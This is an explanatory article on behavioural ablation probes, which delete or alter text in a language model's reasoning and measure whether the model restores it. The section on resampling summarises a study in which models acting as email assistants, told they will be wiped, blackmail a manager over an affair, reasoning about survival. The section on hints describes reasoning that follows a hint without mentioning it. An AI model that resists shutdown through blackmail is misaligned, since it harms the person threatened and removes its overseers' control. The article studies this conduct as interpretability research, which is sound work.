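# What behavioural ablation probes can and cannot reveal about a model's internal structure

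## What is deleted, what is observed and what is claimed

A behavioural ablation probe is an experiment on a language model, an AI system that continues a text one piece at a time. The experimenter deletes, replaces or masks part of the text that the model reads or has already written, lets the model continue, and checks whether the later output restores what is missing. If it does, or if the model reaches the answer it would have reached without the change, the result is a textual repair. The experiment is easy to run and needs no access to the model's internals, but people often want to use it to draw conclusions about them. Whether the results support such a conclusion depends a good deal on what the conclusion is.

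The word ablation comes from biology, where it means removing part of an organism. Allen Newell brought it into AI in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. There it meant removing one component of a system and measuring how well the rest performs. Behavioural ablation stretches the term, because it deletes text rather than a component of the system.

### How a model gets from text to the next token

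Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains from the beginning. Software first splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words, single digits) and looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each one. Each vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, also called blocks. The layers transform the vectors using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every text. The numbers the network computes while processing a particular text are its activations, which change from text to text.

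Write $x_i^l$ for the vector at text position $i$ after layer $l$. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, each layer does this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^l = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Attn is attention, the only step in which one position uses information from others. FFN is a feedforward network, which works on each position separately. Both add their result to the existing vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. So a number added at layer 10 may still be present at layer 40, whether or not any layer in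 between used it.

In attention, the network computes three further vectors at every position, a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values weighted by those proportions. Each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, in units called attention heads. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

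Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, and the software can store them. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) defines this key-value cache as the keys and values of all past positions at each layer. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes how each new token's query reads every stored entry, after which the token adds one entry per layer. The entries for a sentence are computed from a residual stream that has already drawn on all the text before it. If an experimenter deletes a sentence but keeps the cache for later sentences, traces of the deleted content may therefore remain. Processing the edited text again from the start removes them.

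### A deleted total

Suppose a question runs: a library has 23 books on one shelf and 19 on another, and lends out 15; how many are left? A model writes: "The two shelves hold 42 books. Then the library lends out 15. That leaves 27." The experimenter deletes the first sentence and the last, so that the solution now consists only of the remark about lending. The software processes this shortened text afresh and the model continues it: "The shelves held 23 + 19 = 42 books at first, so 42 − 15 = 27 are left." The intermediate total is back. (The last sentence had to go only so that the model would have something left to write. The deletion under study is the sentence with the 42.)

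An experimenter might use this result to support any of five claims, ordered here from the one that implies least about the model's internals to the one that implies most.

1. Dependence: the output depends on the deleted sentence.
2. Recoverability: the remaining text and the weights suffice to produce the 42.
3. Representation: a named internal state carries the 42 before the model writes it.
4. Use: the output depends on that state.
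5. Separateness: holding or restoring the 42 has a component of its own, which one could disturb alone.

### Dependence and recoverability

Ablation tests dependence by comparing two runs. For a single token, the usual measure, given by Ferrando and colleagues, is the probability of some output $w$ with the full text minus its probability with token $i$ removed, or $f_w(x) - f_w(x_{-i})$. If nothing changes, the usual conclusion is that the token had no influence. The same difference can be computed for a whole sentence, but the result depends on which output is chosen. In the library example, the final answer is 27 either way, so by this measure the deleted sentence had no influence on it. But the text just after the remark about lending does change. The model went straight to the subtraction when the sentence was present but went back to the shelves when it was deleted, and this repair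 is itself a sign of dependence.

Even for the 27, "no influence" is too strong. The model may well have taken the 42 from the sentence when it was present, and it could add 23 and 19 again once the sentence was deleted. An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the sentence given everything else on the page, but not that it ignored the sentence when it was there.

Recoverability is the claim closest to what the experimenter observes. If the model reliably writes 42 when given only the shortened text, then that text and the weights are enough to produce the answer, almost by definition. Shortened text is often enough. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five models that write out long solutions to hard mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model got wrong at least four times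 in five when it had to answer immediately, and they removed any step that gave the answer away. They then kept deleting steps as long as at least four of five sampled completions were correct and the remaining text was still something the model might plausibly have written. With their best method for choosing what to delete, the steps that had to stay averaged between 18 and 31 per cent of the solution, measured up to the point where it already sufficed for the answer. Most steps in such solutions can therefore be deleted without preventing the model from reaching the answer.

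A model also does not need practice with damaged text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. When 40 per cent of the earlier numbers were corrupted, their model still got the next one right about half the time. Writing the 42 again may therefore involve no real repair process. The model may just be continuing the text in front of it, and a sensible continuation needs the total. Garg and Beck also warn that matching outputs alone do not show whether the computation behind them survived the damage, and the remaining three claims concern that computation.

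### Why a representation needs an address

Suppose for simplicity that 42 is a single token. Just before the model writes it, the scores for the next token are a fixed linear function of the last layer's vector at that position, $x_n^L W_U$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. If 42 scores highest, that vector determined it. The claim that "the model represented 42 before writing it" is therefore uninformative on its own, because it is true of every model that ever writes 42 as its top choice, including one that had computed nothing about the total until the very last layer.

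*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained several probes to identify the number a model was about to write from its activation at the equals sign. A trained probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and guesses some quantity. It shares only the word "probe" with a behavioural ablation probe. The better of the trained probes were right about 92 per cent of the time in the top layers. The depth is the informative part of this result, because accuracy rose sharply between layers 15 and 20, which places the number at the equals sign from a certain layer on.

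A claim worth testing therefore specifies a layer and a position. For the library it might be "layer 14, at the full stop after 'lends out 15'", several tokens before the 42 appears. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) at least names its layers. The study applied the unembedding matrix to the middle layers of LLaMA 3.2-3B, and in 2,799 of 4,401 prompts the intermediate result of a calculation was the top-scoring token at some layer between 16 and 27. A claim can also deliberately cover all layers. Nikankin and colleagues pooled every layer's activations over the tokens of one solution step, and a probe could predict from these with at least 80 per cent accuracy whether the step was removable. This result is not trivial, because the activations at a step are computed before the later steps that settle whether the solution needed it.

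The most thorough search for an intermediate total comes from Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (CoT is chain of thought, the written working). Their problems resemble the library sum without the story, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" They trained a separate probe for every combination of layer, position and variable. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes before the written solution recovered the intermediate value B 50.5 per cent of the time and the answer A 17.9 per cent. Within the solution, the best probes recovered both nearly every time. Kudo and colleagues concluded that the model works these values out as it writes, and had not derived them on first reading the problem. If that also holds for the library sum, the model calculated the restored 42 afresh and had no hidden copy of it after the text was deleted.

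Probe scores are hard to interpret, though, whether they are high or low. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested probes on a much simpler quantity, a digit copied straight from the question. Merin made sets of ten questions that differed only in that digit and looked at the last token of the prompt. A probe that could compare the ten versions identified the digit 79 to 97 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model, so the digit was certainly there. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was right 12 to 27 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 10, and never more than 52 per cent even after 45,000 training questions. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. A successful probe is also ambiguous, because every token Merin varied left a trace at that position, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. A probe that appears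 to find 42 at the full stop may be detecting traces of 23 and 19 and doing part of the addition itself.

### Use and separateness

Even if the 42 is present at the full stop, the model might not use it and might instead add 23 and 19 again from the question. In a clear example from Merin, the prompts called for the capital of the country containing a given city, so Qwen2.5-7B needed the country but never wrote it. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country 92 to 100 per cent of the time from layer 12 on. Merin then replaced the activation there with the one from a prompt about a city in another country, which is called activation patching. Through layer 20, this did not change the answer. The same replacement at the city's own token, in layers 4 to 12, switched the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84 per cent of prompts. No probe could have revealed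 that the answer depended on only one of the two places where the country was readable.

Deleting a sentence does not let the experimenter make that distinction either. The deletion can change the activations at every later position in every layer, so the experimenter cannot attribute the resulting output to any one state.

To claim that a mechanism is separate, we need evidence that it is selective as well as evidence that the model uses it. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* reports that removing attention from layer 0, the first layer, produced wrong answers in 95.7 per cent of cases, but a first layer that every task needs would give the same figure. For the library, better evidence would be a disturbance that stops the model restoring the total but leaves its subtraction intact, preferably along with a second disturbance that has the opposite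 effect (a double dissociation). There may be no such separate component. Garg and Beck removed four, six or all eight attention heads from a single layer of their small model, and accuracy, averaged over the layers they tried, stayed close to its original level. At least in that model, recovery did not depend on any one group of heads within a layer.

### Damaging a system and changing what it reads

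Deleting the sentence about the 42 books changes the model's input but leaves its weights as they were. This is the main problem with comparing the method to neuropsychology, a comparison suggested by the terms "ablation" and "dissociation". Neuropsychologists infer how the healthy brain is organised from what patients lose after damage, and that damage changes the brain itself. A closer human comparison is a healthy person doing the sum after someone has torn a line of working off the page.

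In component ablation, the counterpart of a lesion, the experimenter removes the contribution of part of the network, such as an attention head. Later parts sometimes make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. Garg and Beck treat self-repair as related to, but distinct from, recovery from damaged input. The two are easy to confuse because both end with a correct output, but recovery from damaged input is not evidence of self-repair, since nothing was removed from the network.

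When a model writes out its working, the written text is arguably part of the system. Kudo and colleagues found that they could change the final answer by intervening on activations in the written solution, but not by intervening on those from the first reading of the problem. The model therefore seems to store its values in the solution, and deleting a line does remove a stored value. But the mechanism that produced the value is still intact, so the model can regenerate what was lost, which a patient with a lesion may be unable to do.

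The difference matters as much for interpreting failures as for interpreting repairs. A patient who can no longer do a task may have lost a capacity, whereas a model that does not restore deleted text may simply lack the information. If the experimenter had deleted every mention of the 19 books, the model could have reached 42 only by luck, and its failure would not show whether it can add.

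## Making the deletion and measuring the repair

The experimenter first has to decide how much text to delete and from where, because the remaining text affects what the model can restore.

### How much to delete, and from where

In the library example, the experimenter could delete just the token "42". That leaves "The two shelves hold books", which is grammatical and gives no sign that a number is missing, but still mentions the two shelves together. Deleting the whole sentence also removes that hint. With long written reasoning, researchers often work with whole steps, and a step may contain several sentences and state the same value more than once.

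The larger the deletion, the more likely it is to remove something the experimenter did not mean to delete. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, gave models pairs of records such as "Duration = 12 hours" followed by "Duration = 18; use the earlier unit", and asked for the current duration. They then hid all or part of the first record by blocking attention to it. Qwen3-32B gave a complete answer in 36 of 60 cases when the whole record was hidden, and in all 60 when only the old number was hidden. Hiding the whole record had also hidden the word "hours", which the model needed for a complete answer. Someone who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model had trouble with the new duration.

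Whether the model can recover deleted content depends on where the deletion is made. A fact that appears once in the question is lost when deleted, unless a document in the context repeats it. A line of the model's own reasoning is usually the easiest to restore, since the model derived it from the question. To edit that reasoning, the experimenter puts the altered text at the start of the model's turn (a prefill) and lets the model continue.

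The experimenter also has to decide what to do with the text that follows the deletion. In a second set of experiments, Nikankin and colleagues altered one step and left the rest of the solution in place. They compared removing the step, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, and substituting activations averaged over other contexts. The four gave highly correlated outcomes, which they attribute to redundancy, meaning that the model could recover the answer from the other steps. To see the model restore what was deleted, an experimenter usually has to cut the later steps too.

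### What to put in the gap

Most of the options come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first. The model had 175 billion parameters and answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its reasoning averaged about four sentences.

In their simplest test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, put nothing in its place, and asked for the answer at once. On algebra word problems the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time, and on three sets of school science questions less than 10 per cent. They scored each set by the area over a curve that plots how often the shortened reasoning gives the same answer as the full reasoning. The scores ran from 0.02 for the easiest science questions, where the answer hardly ever changed,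 to 0.44 for algebra. The model has no room to restore the deleted text, so this test measures how well it can answer without writing the rest of the reasoning.

Inserting a false value tests whether the model relies on what the text says. Lanham and colleagues had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, and let the original model continue its reasoning from there. The scores were higher on all eight sets, ranging from 0.07 to 0.52. Lanham and colleagues took a changed answer as a sign that the model was not ignoring its reasoning, which seems right. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model might have ignored the mistake or might have corrected it. If the experimenter changes the 42 to 45 and the model still answers 27, only the text in between can show which happened.

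Replacing the reasoning with filler tests whether the model benefits from extra positions to compute at, whatever they contain. Lanham and colleagues used rows of "..." of various lengths and found no gain in accuracy. Accuracy fell slightly on two datasets, and they suggest such rows may be unlike anything in the model's training. Later studies use less filler. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the entire reasoning with a single "...", citing evidence that unrepeated filler gives more reliable measurements.

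Paraphrasing a sentence changes its wording but keeps its content, so it is a useful control for deletion. If paraphrasing does as much damage as deleting, the loss of content may not explain the damage. For Lanham and colleagues' model, paraphrased reasoning gave almost the same accuracy as the original. That result has not held for newer models with much longer reasoning.

### How often reasoning models recover

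The largest set of recovery rates comes from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They tested nine open reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer, on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had already solved. They cut each solution at the step nearest to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its length, made one of seven changes, and sampled eight continuations.

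Two of the changes replaced the last remaining step, one with a paragraph from Wikipedia and the other with the opening of unrelated reasoning. A third made that step unreadable with random characters. Three more added a correct step by another model, a wrong step, and an invented mathematical fact, respectively. The last change paraphrased everything written so far.

Von Recum and colleagues mainly report how often at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models came close to 100 per cent for most changes, and early changes did more harm than late ones. This measure is lenient. If each continuation has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, at least five of eight will succeed in 94 per cent of cases, but all eight in only 17 per cent.

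Plain accuracy shows a wider spread. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B got 99.8 per cent of its answers right after one wrong step was inserted at the 30 per cent mark, and 99.1 per cent after five wrong steps with a paragraph of its own reasoning between them. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4 per cent after one wrong step to 45.6 per cent after five.

Recovery can also take a lot of extra text. After the Wikipedia paragraph, solutions were 53 to 665 per cent longer than the originals, depending on the model.

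Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, although it was supposed to be harmless. It also shortened the solutions of seven models by 22 to 62 per cent and more than tripled the length of those from the other two. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the paraphrase removes expressions of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", which normally lead a model to check its work. About 15 per cent of sentences expressed doubt in untouched reasoning, compared with 7 per cent in the paraphrased text and 8 per cent in the continuations. A judge model rated 92 to 98 per cent of the paraphrases as equivalent to the originals, so lost content is probably not the main cause.

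The wording of a replacement can affect recovery even when its content does not matter. Von Recum and colleagues added the word "Wait" after the unrelated opening. At the earliest cut, this raised the share of logic problems with at least five correct continuations by an average of 20.5 percentage points across the models.

### Removing a sentence until it stays away

One drawback of filler, handwritten sentences and text from other models is that the model being tested would probably not have written them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) have the model write the replacement. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence, let the model generate a new continuation, and repeat this many times. They call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

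In Macar and colleagues' main test case, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, and that the manager in charge is having an affair. In some runs the model threatens to expose him. The researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. A judge model sorted the replies into six outcomes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

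Their first measure of a sentence's effect follows the earlier *Thought Anchors* study by some of the same researchers:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $S_i$ is the original sentence, $T_i$ is its replacement, $A$ is the outcome with the original sentence and $A'$ is the outcome after resampling. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The sign $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. Macar and colleagues test this by converting each sentence to a vector with a separate language model and checking whether the similarity of the two vectors is below the median.

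This measure only ensures that the next sentence is different. The same idea may come back two sentences later, in which case the experiment has delayed it rather than removed it. Macar and colleagues therefore keep removing it:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the target sentence and generate a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the target.
3. If it is close enough to count as the same idea, add one to the count, cut just before that sentence and generate again.
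4. Stop when no sentence is close enough, or after a fixed maximum number of rounds.

The final count is the sentence's resilience. Suppose the model replaces the deleted library sentence with "Let me start with the shelves" and then writes "Together they hold 42". The deleted idea has returned, so the count goes up to one, and the next cut comes just before "Together". A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses the same formula but includes only continuations in which the idea never returns.

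All kinds of sentence in the blackmail reasoning had roughly equal effects on the first measure, but sentences that laid out a plan had larger effects than the others on the second. The first measure probably understated the importance of plans because the models wrote them again after a single deletion. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" were the easiest to remove, with a resilience of about 1 to 4, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Macar and colleagues call this result suggestive rather than definitive because their method does not examine the model's internals.

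Borrowing the second measure raises two problems. First, if an idea nearly always returns, the few continuations without it are unusual and may differ from the rest in other ways that affect the outcome. Second, similarity of meaning is a poor test for numbers, because "The shelves hold 42 books" and "The shelves hold 43 books" may well count as the same idea.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, whereas some on-policy ones reduced it by up to 100 per cent. Part of the reason is that the reasoning continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24 to 28 per cent of off-policy insertions, but after only 11 per cent of on-policy ones. This pattern did not hold on mathematics problems, where 32 per cent of on-policy insertions had no visible effect on the next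 sentences, compared with 9 per cent of handwritten ones. It is therefore unclear whether handwritten edits understate the effect in a probe like the library sum.

The main drawback of resampling is the amount of computation it takes. In a study of how Qwen3-8B judges job applicants, Macar and colleagues used a design that needs less. For each version of a résumé, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. This can show what a kind of sentence usually does, but it provides little information about any particular sentence.

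### Rerunning the text or keeping the cache

An experimenter can delete a sentence and process the remaining text again, or keep the stored keys and values and block attention to the sentence. The model can attend to the same words in both cases, but the activations for those words differ.

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) divides the text into a prefix, the span to delete and a suffix. In the library solution, the span is the sentence with the 42 and the suffix is "Then the library lends out 15." Only the suffix entries can hold traces of the span. In the first layer, each suffix position can attend to the 42 and add information about it to its own residual stream. Every later layer computes its keys and values from that stream, so they may carry that information too.

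Blocking attention sets the scores for the deleted positions to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight. New tokens can no longer attend to the 42 directly, but they can still attend to the suffix entries, which the network computed while the 42 was in the context. A rerun recomputes those entries without the sentence.

When Zhou and colleagues deleted the record containing "hours" and reran the text, Qwen3-32B gave 3 complete answers out of 60, compared with 36 when they hid the same record but kept the cache. The second record said to use the earlier unit, and its cached entries apparently already encoded what that unit was.

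Deleting text also moves everything after it to an earlier position, and this shift might itself affect the answers. Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of the shift from that of recomputing the later states, using 600 questions about facts that had since changed. In one history, Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien, and a later update replaces him with a different creator. The question is who employed the creator according to the earlier records. The researchers hid the original record about the creator, then either recomputed the later states without moving them or moved them without recomputing them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

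| Model | Record hidden, cache kept | Later states recomputed in place | Later states moved, not recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 32.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2 | 60.3 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3 | 44.8 | 82.2 |

Moving the states made almost no difference, so the loss came from recomputing them.

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, found something similar in models they had trained to summarise each block of reasoning and then continue without access to the block. On 30 problems from a mathematics contest, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 66.1 per cent when it kept the summaries' original cache entries and 50.8 per cent when the software recomputed them from the summaries alone. Part of that drop may instead have occurred because the recomputed entries differed from those in training, when the model had always produced its summaries with access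 to the block.

A second experiment by Kontonis and colleagues avoids this problem. They hid a random five-digit number in a block and trained a probe to read its digits from the cache. The next summary did not mention the number, yet the probe got 60 to 70 per cent of the digits right from that summary's cache entries. It got 23 to 27 per cent right from the summary after that, which had no access to the block, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

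To test whether deleted content can be recovered from the remaining text, the experimenter needs to rerun the model on the edited text. Sending that text as a new request normally does this, because standard systems reuse a cache only up to the first token that differs. Some newer systems combine caches from separately processed passages, so it is worth checking how the system handles its cache. Telling the model to ignore a passage does not work as a substitute, because the passage and everything computed from it remain in place. Keeping the original cache helps test whether later activations carry the deleted content, and comparing the result with a rerun estimates how much those activations contribute.

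Even a rerun keeps any text the model wrote under the influence of the deleted passage. If "That leaves 27" had stayed in the library solution, the model could have recovered the 42 by adding 15. The influence can also be much harder to see. Macar and colleagues took 40 multiple-choice problems where a hint, such as a professor's opinion, drew a model towards a wrong answer. For each problem, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and generated 100 continuations. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The network had processed the kept sentences without the hint, so only their wording could have carried the hint's influence.

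### Comparing with the question alone

A high recovery rate may simply mean that the model can solve the problem. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, so a model could have recovered by starting again from the question. One of their tests suggests this, because success depended much more on which model was continuing than on whose reasoning it continued. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1 per cent of problems when it continued reasoning that the smallest model had begun. The smallest model succeeded on 67.1 per cent when continuing QwQ-32B's reasoning, hardly better than the 65.3 per cent it reached with its own.

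The remedy is to run the model from the question alone and count how often the deleted content appears anyway. Suppose the 42 returns in 83 of 100 continuations of the shortened solution, and appears in 80 of 100 runs from the question alone. The difference is 3 percentage points, and the usual approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 11 points either side:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{100} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} \approx 0.11$$

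The interval runs from about −8 to +14 points, so these runs don't show that the earlier reasoning helps the model restore the total, though it could add up to 14 points. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side would take about 1,300 runs in each condition. The problem is also a poor choice for this test, because the model produces the total 80 per cent of the time without the earlier reasoning, which leaves at most 20 points for that reasoning to add.

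The formula treats every run as independent, which is reasonable for repeated runs on one problem. When the runs cover many problems, the interval is usually too narrow, because runs on the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Zhou and colleagues therefore compute their intervals by resampling whole groups of related questions.

The two conditions should differ only in the reasoning under test. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows how easily they can differ in other ways. One condition replaced the model's reasoning with "... So the best answer is:", and another asked for answers without reasoning from the start. Only the first prompt contained worked examples with reasoning, which probably made its task easier. The paper does not compare the two conditions directly.

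### What counts as a repair

The simplest way to score a repair is to check whether the exact deleted content reappears. For a number this is quick and usually right, but a model that ends with the check "27 + 15 = 42" has written the number without restoring the lost step. Scoring only the final answer can also count a failed repair as a success if the claim is about the total. The model could take all 15 loans from the second shelf, leaving 4, then add the 23 from the first to reach 27 without ever writing 42.

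The score for any answer longer than a number has to allow for different wording, so it depends on what the grader compares the answer with. Zhou and colleagues had a model grade Qwen3-32B's answers to 92 questions about stories, before and after they hid outdated passages. The share of complete answers fell from 55.4 to 45.7 per cent when the grader compared them with the source text. With a short reference answer as the standard, the same outputs appeared to improve by 2.2 points, but the change was within the margin of error. The short references omitted details that the question had asked for.

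Some studies compare the probabilities of two candidate answers instead of scoring the written answer, which can also mislead. In the task with durations, hiding the old record strengthened the preference for the new value over the old one in all eight models that Zhou and colleagues tested, but six of them gave fewer complete answers. Some left out the unit, and others gave the right quantity and then failed to stop. Failures to stop should have a separate category, because the model did recover the right quantity.

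It also matters whether the model comments on the problem. If the text has 45 where it should have 42, the model can correct the error explicitly ("Wait, 23 + 19 is 42") or recover silently by continuing with 42. Silent recovery leaves a contradiction in the written reasoning, so that reasoning may not be a faithful account of how the model got its answer. After a plain deletion, nothing in the text is wrong, so silence is less revealing.

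To measure explicit correction, von Recum and colleagues used a model to label whether each of the 20 sentences after an intervention expressed doubt. Its labels agreed well with those of four human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 15 per cent of sentences in reasoning without an intervention also expressed doubt, so only the excess over that rate counts as a response to the intervention. Doubt rose straight after most interventions and returned to its normal level within about five sentences, so averaging over a long continuation could hide the increase.

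Another approach is to ask the model to find the change. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) puts instructions for doing this in the user's message and starts the model's turn with the altered reasoning. This measures something different from spontaneous correction, because a model might find an edit when told to look for one but pass over it when solving the problem normally.

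## Finding out where the repaired text came from

Suppose the deleted 42 comes back in most continuations. The model may have copied it from elsewhere in the text, inferred it from what is left of the solution, or worked it out again from the question. It may also have memorised the problem during training, or written a number that fits. To find out which, the experimenter has to change one possible source at a time and see whether the restored number changes with it.

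### Five possible sources

Copying is easy to rule out in a three-line solution but harder in longer texts, which often repeat information. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, needed clinical notes with one fact missing. Of the 1,791 facts they located in complete notes, 32 per cent appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models rejected 44 per cent of the attempts, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally. So the experimenter should search the remaining text for the deleted content in any form ("forty-two", "three and a half dozen") and delete or change whatever turns up. If the experimenter changes a leftover 42 to 45 and the model then writes 45, the model was probably copying.

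Text can also imply something without stating it. *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) removed the evidence in clinical notes about which of two events came first, then checked the notes for leftover cues. On notes that passed the strictest check, BERT, a small language model, still gave the right order in 56.8 per cent of the cases it answered, down from 94.6 per cent before the edit. The sample was small (the 95 per cent interval runs from 41 to 71), but BERT apparently did better than always giving the most common answer, which would have been right about 35 per cent of the time. The check may have missed some cues, or BERT may have learned the order in which such events usually happen.

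Changing the question is more informative than the comparison with the question alone described earlier, which does not show what the model did when it continued the shortened solution. If the 19 becomes 29 and the restored total becomes 52, the model used the numbers in the question. The experimenter can also make the changed question conflict with the rest of the solution by leaving "That leaves 27" in place, and then ask how many books there were at first. Working backwards gives 27 + 15 = 42, while adding the shelves gives 52. This test shows which source the model uses when the two conflict, but the model may use a different one when they agree.

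If the problem and its solution were in the training data, the model might restore a deleted line from memory. Changing the numbers makes this unlikely, as long as the new sum is no harder than the old one. In the library example, 27 and 18 would work, since adding them also involves a carry. The experimenter may not be free to change the content of real documents, but statistical tests can help assess whether a text was in the training data. *BenchChecker* (2026) compares several of these for code repositories. These tests sometimes flag text that was not in the training data, so a positive result is not conclusive.

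Finally, the model may write something merely because it is plausible. The control is to remove the information that determines the answer and count how often the answer appears anyway. In the library question, the experimenter could replace both numbers with "some books". (42 is a poor choice of total here, because it is so popular in jokes and examples.)

### What the library sum can still support

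The table applies these controls to the shortened solution, which now says only "Then the library lends out 15."

| Possible source | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Look for another 42 and change it | The restored number changes too |
| Inference from the remaining solution | Delete the word "Then", which hints at an earlier step | The total returns less often |
| Recomputation from the question | Change 19 to 29 in the question | The model writes 52 |
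| Memorised text | Use 27 and 18 instead | The model still writes 42, or restores the correct total much less often |
| Plausibility | Remove both numbers from the question | 42 appears about as often as before |

Recomputation is by far the most likely source of the 42. The model could not have copied it, because 42 appears nowhere else in the text. The remark about lending does not imply that number, so inference could at most have prompted the model to go back a step.

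The claim that the continuation depends on the sentence holds wherever the repaired text came from, because it is based on the difference between continuations with and without the sentence. It still needs a check that the difference comes from losing this particular sentence and not from the disruption that any edit would cause.

Removed text is recoverable if the remaining text and the model's weights are enough to restore it, whether the model copies, infers, recomputes or has memorised it. A guess does not show recoverability, because the model would then produce the 42 no more often than it does when the numbers are missing. Recoverability alone is little evidence of ability. The model may have copied the 42, which would mean the text was redundant, or memorised the solution, which would be no evidence that it can add.

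None of these sources supports the claims of representation, use or separateness. The experimenter also can't establish that a hidden copy exists by eliminating the alternatives. If all five tests came out negative and the 42 still returned, the most likely explanation would be a missed cue or a cache left over from the original text.

### When the deleted text does not come back

A failed repair might mean that models are bad at noticing gaps. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbsenceBench* with poems, number sequences and pull requests (proposed changes to computer code). They deleted about a tenth of the lines or numbers, gave 14 models both the complete and the shortened version, and asked them to list what was missing. The F1 score combines the share of missing items that the model listed with the share of listed items that were missing. The best model, Gemini-2.5-flash,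 averaged 71.2 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69.6 and the weakest, Mixtral-8x7B, 14.7. No model scored above 40 on pull requests, though a simple program could solve the whole task.

Added lines were much easier to find than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tried scored about 99.5 per cent on poems and at least 86.2 per cent on pull requests. The researchers suggest that attention explains the difference, because a query can match the keys of an inserted line, while a deleted line has no position, and so no keys, in the shortened text.

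To test this idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9 to 83.3 per cent, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama-4-Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. These gains fit the explanation, but a marker also shows where to look, which would help whatever made the task hard. Even without a marker, a gap leaves some evidence that attention can use. If line 9 follows line 7, the network can compare that pair with the complete version, where line 8 comes between them.

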